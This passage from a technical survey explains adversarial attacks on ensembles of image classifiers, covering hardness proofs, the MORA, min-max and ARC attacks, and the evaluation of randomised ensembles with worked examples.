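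A successful attack on averaged logits always fools some set of members, but the attacker doesn't have to choose that set in advance. Perdomo and Singer show that a weighted average of linear two-class members fails exactly when the combined weighted margins of the wrong members exceed those of the members that are still right. They conclude that the ensemble is only as good as its "weakest weighted majority", where a majority is determined by weighted margin rather than number of members. In the original example, A is a weighted majority by itself.

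### Why the search is hard for large ensembles

With $k$ classes, $M$ members can label an input in $k^M$ ways. Perdomo and Singer divide the input space into one region per labelling, so each member gives the same answer throughout a region. If the members are linear, every region is convex with flat sides. Finding the point in a region nearest the original input is then a quadratic programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The attacker can solve one programme per region, discard the regions beyond the budget, and keep the one that fools the most members, or the most probable ones.

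Many of these regions can be empty. In the three-member example, only six of the eight combinations of right and wrong answers occur, because the other two would require A and C to err together. In two dimensions, $M$ straight boundaries create at most $1 + M + M(M-1)/2$ regions, a number that grows quadratically with $M$. Images have thousands of dimensions, where the number of regions can grow exponentially with $M$.

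Perdomo and Singer show that one version of the problem is NP-complete, so no known alternative to the enumeration solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. In this version, the attacker has to make the randomised ensemble's expected error equal exactly some number $B$. Their proof starts from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. They create one ensemble member for each number and use that number as the probability of drawing it. Each member depends only on the sign of its own input value. The original input lies at the origin, so the attacker can fool any chosen subset of members with an arbitrarily small change. Finding the right subset is then as hard as solving Subset Sum. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a target of 0.7, for example, the attacker must work out that the first and third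 members are the ones to fool.

But an attacker rarely wants an expected error of exactly 0.7. In the same construction, an attacker can easily reach the largest possible error by moving every input value slightly in the harmful direction, which makes all the members fail. The theorem establishes that reaching an exact error is hard, but its proof doesn't settle whether causing the most damage is hard.

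Meunier and colleagues supply the missing result, for linear members that the ensemble draws with equal probability. Their argument exchanges the roles of data and classifier. Suppose someone has a set of labelled points $a_1, \dots, a_L$, with labels $t_k = \pm 1$, that no linear classifier separates perfectly. Finding the weights $w$ that classify the largest number of these points correctly is an NP-hard problem, that is, at least as hard as every NP-complete one. Now build an ensemble with one member per point, whose margin after a change $\delta$ to the input is

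$$\mu_k(\delta) = b + t_k\,(a_k \cdot \delta)$$

where $b$ is a small positive number. Every member is right when $\delta = 0$. Member $k$ errs when $t_k\,(a_k \cdot (-\delta))$ exceeds $b$, and in that case the linear classifier with weights $w = -\delta$ gets point $k$ right. In the other direction, take the best classifier $w$, scale it to the length of the budget and use $-w$ as the attack. It fools every member whose point $w$ classifies correctly, as long as $b$ is small enough. The largest set of members that one change can fool therefore corresponds to the largest set of points that one linear classifier can get right. A fast method for the first problem would also solve the second.

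(Meunier and colleagues sketch the argument with $b = 0$ and count a margin of zero as an error. Taken literally, the attacker would then fool every member without changing anything, so the version here adds the small margin.)

The correspondence turns the gradients of A, B and C into the points (10, 0), (0, 2) and (−1.6, 0), all labelled +1. No line through the origin has the first and third points strictly on the same side, so the best classifier classifies two of the three points correctly.

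The result extends to majority voting. Adding members that never err raises the number of original members an attacker must fool to get a majority. A fast attack on majority votes would therefore provide a fast way to check whether any given number of the original members, above half, can be fooled at once.

This kind of hardness concerns the worst case as the ensemble grows, so it does not protect typical ensembles or small ones.

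### Why small ensembles are easy to search

Perdomo and Singer prove that if the number of linear members stays fixed while the input grows, an attacker can find the best set of members to fool in polynomial time. They regard fewer than five members as typical of the literature. With two classes, five members have 31 non-empty subsets and ten have 1,023. Against a majority vote, the attacker can skip most of these, because adding a member to a set never makes the set easier to fool. That leaves 10 groups of three for five members and 352,716 groups of eleven for 21 members. Searching the larger number takes a lot of computation for one input, but it is feasible. Extra classes increase the number of possibilities, so five members and ten classes give 100,000 possible labellings.

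Perdomo and Singer attacked sets of five linear classifiers trained to recognise MNIST digits. They blanked out a different random 75% of the pixels for each classifier so that the members would differ. They set the $\ell_2$ budget between the smallest and largest perturbations needed to fool a single member, so that some members could be fooled within the budget and others could not. They repeated the comparison with five ImageNet networks of different designs. The table gives the average accuracy of the five members on 100 images under three attacks, which is also the expected accuracy of an ensemble that picks one member uniformly at random.

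| Attack | Linear, digits 0 and 1 | Linear, digits 0 to 2 | ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single member | 80% | 80% | 70.2% |
| Attack on the average of the members | 33.8% | 31.4% | 26.2% |
| Joint attack on all five | 12.8% | 12% | 16.2% |

In the first row, 80% of answers remain correct because the attack fools its target and none of the other four members. This is unsurprising, since the members use mostly different pixels. Attacking the average does far better but leaves over twice as many correct answers as the exact search in the last row. Perdomo and Singer explain that a member still contributes to the average's gradient after it has been fooled, so part of the budget goes on pushing it further. The same thing happened to A with a perturbation of 0.347.

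For the ImageNet networks, the joint attack is an approximation, because their decision regions have curved boundaries and a quadratic programme no longer finds the nearest point. Perdomo and Singer instead ran PGD on a sum of losses, one per member. Each loss drops to zero once its member errs, so the attack then works only on the members it has not yet fooled. Its advantage over the averaged attack may also come partly from the number of steps. The joint attack took 40 steps, while the averaged attack was tried only with the recommended five and neighbouring values.

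If the members are linear and each member's loss is its margin when positive and zero otherwise, the summed loss is convex, so PGD gets arbitrarily close to its minimum. When one change within the budget can fool every member, that minimum is zero and the attack approaches such a change.

When no change fools every member, a low sum of margins does not always mean many errors. If the gradients of A, B and C are scaled to unit length, as in Perdomo and Singer's proof, and the budget is 0.3, moving along the first axis changes A's and C's margins by equal and opposite amounts. The sum is smallest at (0, −0.3), where all three members still classify correctly, even though a change of 0.1 would fool A. In the experiment with digits 0 and 1, a version of this attack that reweighted the members over 30 rounds left an average accuracy of 29.7%, compared with 13.6% when an exact search replaced PGD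 in each round.

Exact search takes much more computation for networks than for linear members, and the number of members is only part of the reason. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that attacking even a single ReLU network is NP-hard. Gross and colleagues prove that deciding whether one change fools every network in a set is also NP-hard. With linear members and two classes, deciding this takes a single convex programme.

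Gross and colleagues nevertheless ran an exact search on a very small scale. They translated the networks and the attack into a mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passed it to a commercial solver. Each ensemble had two or three networks that distinguished between two digits or two traffic signs in images of 6 × 6 to 10 × 10 pixels. The solver solved most instances within a minute, but two traffic-sign instances exceeded the two-hour limit. In some cases it proved that no attack of the stated kind existed, which a failed run of PGD cannot do.

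They also compared the joint search with attacks computed for one network at a time, on eleven instances with three networks each. They scored an attack by the error rate of whichever network it fooled least often. The best single-network attack scored between 0.25 and 0.75, and choosing at random among the three single-network attacks scored 0.33. The joint search scored 1 on every instance, so it fooled all three networks on every image. The attack budgets were 60 to 1,000 in the $\ell_1$ norm, for images of at most 100 pixels. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that would be enough to replace almost the whole image, so the scores are little evidence of how the attacks perform with small changes. But the single-network attacks had the same budgets and still missed changes that fooled all three networks.

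## How do attacks on a fixed ensemble find the weak members?

Exact search soon takes too much computation with neural networks, so most attacks on ensembles follow gradients. The simplest runs PGD on the ensemble's combined output, but it often fails on ensembles that are easy to fool. Later attacks give each member its own weight and adjust the weights during the attack.

### Why PGD on the combined output stalls

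Take an ensemble that averages probabilities over two classes. If member $m$ gives the correct class probability $p_m$ and has margin $\mu_m$, the gradient of the average probability $\bar p$ is

$$\nabla_x \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)\,\nabla_x \mu_m$$

The factor $p_m(1-p_m)$ is 0.2 for a margin of 1, 0.045 for a margin of 3 and 0.000006 for a margin of 12. A very confident member therefore has almost no influence on the direction of the attack, even if its margin falls so steeply that a small change to the input would fool it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so a small gradient does no harm in itself unless it rounds to zero, but the least confident members determine those signs.

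The second failure occurs when the members' gradients point in different directions and cancel. Suppose two members both have a margin of 1, and their margins depend on a single input value with gradients 3 and −3. The gradient of the average probability is then zero, but lowering the value by 1 changes the margins to −2 and 4 and reduces the average probability from 0.73 to 0.55. A random start would avoid this exact cancellation, but partial cancellation can still point the attack in a poor direction. If the ensemble averages logits instead, changing the input value can't help the attack, because the average margin of these two members stays at 1.

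Yu and colleagues observed both problems in ensembles whose members were trained to differ. For one ensemble of three, they plotted the average loss around images on which ten steps of PGD had failed. The loss was nearly flat in the direction of the attack when the ensemble averaged probabilities or voted, but not when it averaged logits.

### How MORA weights the members

MORA, short for model-reweighing attack, adds the members' own logits to the attack's loss, so that the gradient has a route to the input that avoids the averaged probabilities. It multiplies each member's logits by a weight that is meant to reflect how easily the attacker can change the ensemble's answer through that member. For averaged probabilities and for voting, the weight is

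$$\lambda_m = \mathbb{1}\{\mu_m > 0\}\;\frac{1}{\tau M}\;s_r\,(1 + s_y - s_r), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(f_m(x)/\tau)$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $r$ is the member's strongest rival class and $\tau$ is a temperature. The expression after the indicator is the rate at which the member's contribution to the ensemble's margin falls as the rival's logit rises. It is largest for members that are nearly undecided. The indicator removes any member that already errs. For averaged logits the weight is simply 1 for each member that is still right and 0 for the others.

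With two classes, the formula reduces to $2 s_y s_r/(\tau M)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$, the weighted logits give the same direction as PGD on the averaged probabilities, except that they leave out members that already misclassify the input. As $\tau$ grows, the weights become more equal and confident members regain their influence. Yu and colleagues used a temperature of 5 for averaged probabilities and 10 for voting, and found that the results changed little over a fairly wide range of temperatures.

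The full loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}\Big(\beta\,\mathrm{norm}\big(\textstyle\sum_m \lambda_m f_m(x)\big) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{norm}\big(f_E(x)\big),\; y\Big)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $f_E$ is the ensemble's combined output and $\beta$ sets the mixture. The function norm divides a set of scores by its own margin, so that the margin becomes 1 and the final softmax does not saturate. It returns zero if the margin is already negative. The attack treats the weights and the divisors as constants when it computes the gradient. Because of the division, only the ratios between the weights matter.

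Mixing in the ensemble's own loss guards against a side effect of dropping members that err. For the three linear members A, B and C from earlier, with margins $1 + 10\delta_1$, $1 + 2\delta_2$ and $1 - 1.6\delta_1$, the smallest change that defeats their averaged logits has size 0.347 and pushes A far past its boundary. With $\beta = 1$ and small steps, the attack would stop pushing A as soon as A erred. Attacking only B and C would then raise $\delta_1$ until A was right again, and the attack would hover around $\delta_1 = -0.1$. From there, the average margin reaches zero only at $\delta_2 = -1.08$, a change about three times as large as necessary. With $\beta = 0$, the attack uses only the ensemble's loss and avoids this problem. MORA tries $\beta$ values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for up to 100 steps each.

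MORA takes steps like PGD's, but the step size starts at $2\varepsilon$ and falls towards zero along a cosine curve, so the early steps can cross the whole allowed range. Momentum then combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement. The run stops as soon as the ensemble misclassifies the input. A longer version adds 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10.

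### One update with three members

An invented example with three members, P, Q and R, shows what the weights do. Each input has two values, and each member assigns it to one of two classes. The ensemble averages the members' probabilities. R already misclassifies the input under attack, but the average probability of the correct class is 0.74. The attacker may change each value by at most 0.2.

| Member | Margin | Margin gradient | $\ell_\infty$ attack cost | Weight in PGD | Weight in MORA ($\tau = 5$) |
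|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | (100, 0) | 0.12 | 0.000004 | 0.0102 |
| Q | 3 | (−5, 5) | 0.30 | 0.0301 | 0.0305 |
| R | −1 | (−2, 4) | already wrong | 0.1311 | 0 |

To find P's weight in MORA, for example, divide its margin of 12 by 5. The result, 2.4, gives probabilities of 0.917 and 0.083, so the weight is 2 × 0.917 × 0.083 / 15 = 0.0102.

PGD computes the weighted sum of the members' gradients, here (−0.41, 0.67), and steps against it, raising the first value and lowering the second. This pushes R further past its boundary and makes P even more confident. It also pushes Q towards an error, but the perturbation budget is too small to fool Q. At the limit of (0.2, −0.2), the correct class still has an average probability of 0.61.

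MORA's weighted gradient is (0.86, 0.15), so the attack lowers both input values. At (−0.2, −0.2), P's margin is −8, Q's is still 3 and R's is −1.4. The average probability of the correct class is 0.38, so the ensemble misclassifies the input.

MORA gives Q three times P's weight, although a much smaller perturbation is enough to fool P. The weight depends on a member's logits, not on the size of its input gradient. P still dominates the step because the attack multiplies each member's weight by its gradient, and P's gradient is so steep. MORA's "ease of attack" therefore differs from the size of the perturbation needed to fool a member, and the attack finds the members that small perturbations can fool by combining weight and gradient.

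### How much faster is it, and why?

Yu and colleagues compared MORA with PGD, C&W and AutoAttack's two gradient attacks on ensembles of three, five or eight small CIFAR-10 networks. C&W uses a penalty instead of a projection to keep the change small. Each of the other attacks ran for 500 iterations, and the table shows how many iterations MORA needed to outperform them all. GAL trains members so that their gradients point in different directions, while DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples made from the others.

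| Combination rule | DVERGE with 3, 5 and 8 members | GAL with 3, 5 and 8 members |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 7, 8, 10 | 213, 14, 31 |
| Voting | 82, 26, 50 | none reported, 28, 34 |
| Averaged logits | 20, 21, 23 | 412, 22, 31 |

MORA's speed advantage is usually between six- and thirtyfold, and about seventyfold at best. In the slowest cases, all on the three-member GAL ensemble, the best attacks left less than 1% accuracy, so MORA could lower it little further. A version of MORA without reweighting was faster at first but made little progress after about ten iterations.

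Yu and colleagues tested which parts of MORA matter by starting from plain PGD and adding one component at a time. They attacked twelve ensembles, three for each of four defences, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01. The table shows their results averaged over the twelve ensembles, and each row down to "several target classes" includes the components above it.

| Attack | Accuracy left: averaged probabilities | Accuracy left: voting | Accuracy left: averaged logits |
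|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 29.9% | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| + momentum | 27.3% | 23.8% | 25.3% |
| + stopping at the first success | 25.8% | 20.7% | 24.5% |
| + cosine step size | 23.0% | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| + member logits | 18.7% | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| + normalised logits | 18.2% | 18.2% | 21.0% |
| + reweighting | 17.3% | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| + several target classes | 16.9% | 13.6% | 20.5% |
| AutoAttack, for comparison | 19.8% | 18.4% | 20.7% |

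The reweighting that gives the attack its name lowers accuracy by four percentage points for voting, less than one point for averaged probabilities, and almost nothing for averaged logits. For averaged probabilities, the largest gain comes from using the members' logits directly, which bypasses the saturated probabilities. That row also replaces random restarts with the sweep over $\beta$, so the sweep may account for some of the gain. Momentum, early stopping and the step size account for more than half of the improvement over PGD under every rule, and they would also help against a single network.

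AutoAttack already includes refinements of this kind, so it is the fairer comparison. It used up to 4,900 iterations per image, while MORA used 500 before adding target classes. MORA was clearly stronger against ensembles that average probabilities or vote. The two were about equal against ensembles that average logits, which is expected if the members' gradients mostly do cancel there and no softmax hides the members' logits.

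### How few members have to err

Yu and colleagues found that MORA could change the answer of an eight-member ensemble by fooling only three members when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and only two when it averaged logits. Both results fit the arithmetic. With two classes, three members that are certain of the wrong answer outweigh the other five if those five give the correct class an average probability below 80%. Two such members outweigh the other six only if the six average below 67%, whereas averaging logits sets no such threshold.

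Under voting, an attack had to fool at least half of the members, yet voting was the least robust rule for most of the ensembles. The number of wrong members is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort. An attacker can split a vote of eight by narrowly fooling four members, but under averaging, those four narrow errors do little to offset the margins of the members that are still right.

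### Putting weight on the members that still resist

MORA gives more weight to members that are close to being fooled. Other attacks instead move weight towards the members they have not yet fooled.

Perdomo and Singer treat the attack as a game in which a defender picks one member and an attacker picks a change to the input. The attack starts with equal weights and repeats two steps. It looks for the change $\delta_t$ that fools the largest total weight of members, and then updates each weight by

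$$w_m^{t+1} \propto w_m^{t}\,(1-\eta)^{\ell_m(\delta_t)}$$

where $\ell_m$ is 1 if the change fools member $m$ and 0 if not. With five members and 30 rounds, they set $\eta = \sqrt{\ln 5/30}$, or about 0.23. If the first change fools four of the five, the weight of the one that resisted rises from 20% to 24.5%. After several such rounds it is heavy enough for the next change to concentrate on it.

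The attacker ends up with 30 changes and uses one of them at random. This helps when no single change can fool every member. For instance, A and C never err together, but an attacker with a budget above 0.625 can fool each of them half the time by alternating between a change that fools A and one that fools C.

Perdomo and Singer measured this by taking the member most likely to be right on each image and averaging its accuracy over the images. They used the exact search for the linear members and PGD on a sum of losses for the networks.

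| Attack | Five linear members, digits 0 to 2 | Five ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the average of the members | 55% | 55% |
| Joint attack, one round | 30% | 36% |
| Joint attack, 30 reweighted rounds | 16.8% | 24.2% |

For the linear members, the attack on the average needed an $\ell_2$ budget 62% larger than the reweighted attack's to do as much damage, and a single round of the joint attack needed one 20% larger.

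Reweighting spread the errors more evenly across the members but barely increased the total. On ImageNet, the mean accuracy of the five networks fell only from 16.2% to 15.1% between the first round and the last. The method also depends heavily on the search inside each round. When PGD replaced the exact search for the linear members, the best member still had 52% accuracy after 30 rounds, which was barely better for the attacker than the attack on the average.

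In theory, the weights give a near-optimal mixture if every round finds the best change. With five members, the proof guarantees a mixture within 0.1 of the optimum only after about 640 rounds, so the results after 30 rounds are better evidence for the method. The guarantee does not apply to networks, because PGD may miss the best change. The loss the method uses for networks also flattens out for very confident members, as averaged probabilities do.

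Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, look for one change that fools every member. Let $F_m(\delta)$ be a loss that is high while member $m$ resists. The attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{m} w_m F_m(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_m\Big(w_m - \frac{1}{M}\Big)^2$$

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Without the second term, all the weight would go to the member with the highest loss and could jump from one member to another between steps. A large $\gamma$ keeps the weights nearly equal. At every iteration the attack takes one step on the input and one on the weights:

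$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta - \alpha\,\nabla_\delta \sum_m w_m F_m(\delta)\Big)$$

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m + b\left(F_m(\delta) - \gamma\Big(w_m - \frac{1}{M}\Big)\right), \text{ then project so that the weights add up to 1}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $b$ are step sizes. If the losses stayed fixed and no weight reached zero, each weight would settle at $1/M + (F_m - \bar F)/\gamma$, where $\bar F$ is the average loss. A member that resists the attack more than average therefore gets more than an equal share of the weight.

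Wang and colleagues tested the min-max attack on four MNIST networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2. It fooled all four networks at once on 90.2% of the images, compared with 48.2% for an attack that weighted the networks equally. The equal-weight attack left two networks with almost no accuracy and the other two with 41% and 35%. The min-max attack reduced the latter two to 7.4% and 5.8%, while the accuracy of the first two was less than 1.5 points higher than under equal weights. The weight on one of the more resistant networks briefly reached 45%, then fell to about 30% once the attack began to fool it.

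The gain over equal weights depended on the norm and the budget. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0, the success rate against all four members rose from 69.1% to 95.3%, but under an $\ell_0$ budget of 30 changed pixels it rose only from 84.0% to 92.0%. On CIFAR-10, the average relative improvement over equal weights was 17.5%. Gains were largest at moderate budgets, because hardly any change fools every member when the budget is very small, and equal weights are good enough when it is very large.

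The three rules give different weights to P, Q and R. The table shows each member's share after one update. The last two columns start from equal weights and use step sizes from the experiments above. The min-max loss is the margin, cut off at zero.

| Member | Margin | MORA | Multiplicative weights | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 25% | 36% | 47% |
| Q | 3 | 75% | 36% | 29% |
| R | −1 | 0% | 28% | 23% |

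Min-max gives P the largest weight because P has the largest margin, even though a smaller change is enough to fool P than Q. Like MORA, it measures difficulty by the members' outputs, not by the size of the change needed. This error is corrected as the attack proceeds, because P's steep margin soon collapses and the weight moves to Q.

### Which weighting suits which attacker?

An attacker who only has to change the combined answer can ignore the members that are hardest to fool, so it makes sense to weight the easy ones first. Weighting the hard ones first can even prevent such an attack from succeeding. With A, B and C, any move along the first axis that lowers A's margin raises C's, so the largest of the three margins can never fall below 1. A min-max attack with $\gamma = 0$ therefore gains nothing, even though fooling A alone can change the answer given by the averaged logits.

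By contrast, an attack must fool every detector if the system rejects any input that even one of them flags, as in the combination of three detectors that He and colleagues attacked. If the attack fools only the two easiest, the system still rejects the input, and pushing the input further past those two detectors' boundaries doesn't help. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) also aims to find one change that fools every model, and treats each model as a separate objective.

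A majority vote falls between the two cases. The attacker needs to fool about half of the members, so he should start with the ones that are easiest to fool and stop attacking each one as soon as it misclassifies the input. MORA's indicator does this, which may explain why reweighting helps most under voting.

For ensembles that give one combined answer, MORA seems to have had no direct successor by late 2026. Newer weighting schemes combine the attacker's own surrogate models to fool a target the attacker can't inspect. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) both describe such schemes.

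In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who wants to fool most of a pool of separate models and may use several inputs. Their algorithm attacks all the models together, removes those it fools and attacks the rest with a new input. If a joint attack fools none of the remaining models, it attacks one of them alone. With a budget of 0.65, the algorithm would use two inputs to fool A, B and C, one for A and B and another for C. If every joint attack found the best possible input, the algorithm would need at most 3.8 times the smallest possible number of inputs to fool 17 models out of 20.

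They used this count to study 20 varied MNIST classifiers before and after further training on labels from one shared teacher network. The number of inputs needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed. However, the count is only an upper bound, so part of the drop may have come from the joint attack getting better at finding shared weaknesses that already existed.

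## How are ensembles that pick a member at random attacked?

An attacker who knows the members of a randomised ensemble, and how often it uses each one, still cannot know which member will classify a given input, so he looks for a change to the input that lowers the expected accuracy. The obvious method, running PGD on the members' average loss, can miss changes that fool one or more members. On some ensembles, this method overstated robust accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

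### The case for choosing at random

Meunier and colleagues illustrate the benefit of choosing a classifier at random with points on a line. Half the data are in class −1 and lie at 0. The other half are in class +1, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by at most 1. One classifier answers +1 only to the left of −½, and another answers +1 only to the right of ½. Each misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered data, and an attacker who knows which one is in use can make it misclassify every point.

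Suppose a fair coin now decides between the two classifiers for each query. An attacker can move a point at 0 left or right, but either move fools only the classifier on that side. The move therefore works half the time, so the error rate falls from 1 to ¾.

If the attacker always moved these points to the right, the defender could use the left-hand classifier every time and err on only half the data. The attacker should therefore choose the direction by coin toss as well. Neither side can then gain by favouring one classifier or one direction, which is called a mixed Nash equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues prove more generally, for bounded losses, that when both sides may randomise, the lowest error rate the defender can guarantee equals the highest the attacker can force.

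The example compares only these two classifiers and mixtures of them. A classifier that always answered −1 would do better than choosing between the two by coin flip, because it would err on only half the data whatever the attacker did.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) argues for choosing a classifier at random, using a game that penalises the attacker for making changes. In one version the penalty is $\lambda$ for each point moved, so the attacker moves only points that can be pushed across the decision boundary. The strip beside the boundary then contains no points of the class that belongs there. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip, but the relabelled classifier has a different best attack. Therefore, no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best replies to each other.

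Pinot and colleagues then prove that the defender can always improve on a single classifier by mixing it with the best reply to the optimal attack against it. The proof requires the defender to use the original classifier with a probability $\alpha$ larger than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Mixing reduces the attacker's gain from fooling the original classifier on a point from $1-\lambda$ to $\alpha-\lambda$. The gain from fooling only the new classifier is $1-\alpha-\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is below ½. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the first gain falls from 0.9 to 0.85 and the second is −0.05, so the attacker loses by attacking the new classifier alone.

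The result depends on the penalty on the attack, as in Biggio, Fumera and Roli's spam game. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, so does the probability that the theorem allows for the new classifier. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against the usual attacks on images, which carry no penalty.

### How Boosted Adversarial Training builds a pair

Pinot and colleagues based a training method on this result and called it Boosted Adversarial Training, or BAT. It has four steps:

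1. Train one network adversarially. This is the robust member.
2. Create adversarial examples against the robust member from the training images.
3. Train a companion network on these altered images in the ordinary way.
4. Try several probabilities for the random draw and keep the best.

In Pinot and colleagues' main test, the companion answered 20% of the queries. They attacked the pair with 100 steps of adaptive PGD, which follows the gradient of the expected loss

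$$\sum_m \alpha_m L_m(x+\delta, y)$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the probability of drawing member $m$ and $L_m$ is its loss. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, the pair kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the figures were 40% and 26%. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell only from 83% to 80%.

In a BAT pair, the robust member's companion has almost no robustness of its own. In a pair that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained, the companion correctly classified 77.64% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but none after an attack aimed at it. It did well only on the kind of inputs it was trained on, which were made to fool the robust member.

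### Why maximising the expected loss can fail

In one example, an ensemble has two linear members, U and V, and uses each half the time. U's margin is $0.5 + \delta_1$ and V's is $0.5 + \delta_2$, so their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The $\ell_2$ budget is 0.6.

Starting from the original input, adaptive PGD gives both members equal weight and moves diagonally to (−0.424, −0.424), where both margins are 0.076 and both members still classify the input correctly. A step to (−0.6, 0) would lower U's margin to −0.1, which would fool U and halve the expected accuracy. But the average loss there is only 0.609, compared with 0.656 at the diagonal point. Extra steps and restarts do not help, because the attack has already maximised the average loss instead of minimising the expected accuracy.

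Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear members and two classes, every step of adaptive PGD is the same as a step of ordinary PGD against a single imaginary linear classifier whose weights are a mixture of the members' weights. For U and V, this classifier's gradient points along (1, 1), which is not the direction of either member's gradient.

Their formal counterexample relies on two opposite gradients cancelling exactly, which a random start would almost always avoid, but the failure with U and V does not depend on the starting point.

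This result depends on the members' confidence. If all the logits were ten times as large, the average loss would be 0.66 at (−0.6, 0) and only 0.38 at the diagonal point. PGD from a random start would then target one of the members.

The gap can grow with the number of members. If $M$ members have equal margins and gradients of equal size at right angles, an evenly spread change must be $\sqrt{M}$ times as large as the change that fools one of them, or four times as large for 16 members. Perdomo and Singer had already warned in 2019 that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, gradients at right angles need not conflict, because the attacker can change every pixel by the full amount. They conflict when fooling one member requires raising a pixel value and fooling another requires lowering it.

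### The ARC attack, step by step

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), goes through the members one at a time and evaluates each proposed change by the expected accuracy, not by the loss.

For linear members, ARC first computes $\zeta$, the member's distance from the decision boundary at the original input, and the direction $g$ of size 1 that reaches the boundary soonest. It adds a step of size $\beta$ in this direction to the current change $\delta$, then rescales the result to use the whole budget:

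$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta + \beta g}{\|\delta + \beta g\|}$$

ARC accepts $\hat\delta$ if the expected accuracy does not rise. The first member it visits gets a step of the full budget. For a later member with $\zeta < \varepsilon$, the step size is

$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - \zeta}\,d + \rho$$

where $d$ is the member's distance from its boundary at the current point $x + \delta$, and $\rho$ is a small constant, set to $0.05\,\varepsilon$.

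This step is just large enough to guarantee that the candidate fools the member. The current change has already covered $\zeta - d$ of the distance $\zeta$, and the step adds $\beta$. Since $\delta + \beta g$ has size at most $\varepsilon + \beta$, rescaling multiplies it by at least $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\beta)$. The candidate therefore covers at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(\zeta - d + \beta)}{\varepsilon + \beta}$$

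which exceeds $\zeta$ exactly when $\beta > \varepsilon d/(\varepsilon - \zeta)$. The constant $\rho$ makes the inequality strict.

With U and V, ARC runs as follows:

1. For U, the distance is 0.5 and the candidate is (−0.6, 0). The margins become −0.1 and 0.5, so the expected accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, and ARC accepts the candidate.
2. For V, both $\zeta$ and $d$ are 0.5, so $\beta = (0.6/0.1) \times 0.5 + 0.03 = 3.03$. Adding the step gives (−0.6, −3.03), which rescales to (−0.117, −0.589). The margins are now 0.383 and −0.089, so V is wrong and U is right again. The expected accuracy is still 50%, and ARC accepts this candidate too.

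Fooling both members takes a change of size 0.707, so 50% is the best any attacker can do with a budget of 0.6.

For neural networks, ARC estimates $\zeta$ and $g$ from the logit gaps and input gradients at the current point, choosing the rival class whose boundary seems nearest. It loops through all the members 20 times, or 50 times on ImageNet. A step size $\eta$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in the formulas, and a projection keeps the total change within the budget. On CIFAR-100, checking only four rival classes made the attack more than 14 times faster without weakening it.

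### What ARC guarantees, and what it can miss

Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if it always finds a change that lowers the expected accuracy when all the members classify an input correctly and some change within the budget would fool at least one of them. They prove that ARC is consistent for linear members and two classes. If ARC has not fooled any member by the time it reaches one that can be fooled within the budget, the step size guarantees that it fools that member. The acceptance test then prevents the expected accuracy from rising again.

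The guarantee covers one member, not the largest set that a single change can fool. An attacker could get the same guarantee by attacking each linear member separately and keeping the best result. The table shows the expected accuracy of U and V after each attack, with ARC making a single pass.

| Budget | Best possible attack | Adaptive PGD | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
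| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of 0.75, adaptive PGD finds the diagonal change that fools both members, but ARC does not, because its step to fool V leaves too little of the budget to fool U as well. Evaluators therefore need to run both attacks.

ARC visits members in order from most to least probable. Gradient size affects the attack only through the distance $\zeta$, not through the order. When the probabilities are equal, the order is arbitrary but can still change the result. In the earlier example, if members A, B and C are used equally often and the budget is 0.65, the best attack fools A and B together. A single pass of ARC finds this attack in four of the six possible orders, but if C comes between A and B, the pass ends with only one member fooled.

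Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, switched to a random order. This lowered the measured accuracy of nine ensembles that pick each member with equal probability by a further 0.7 to 1.5 points.

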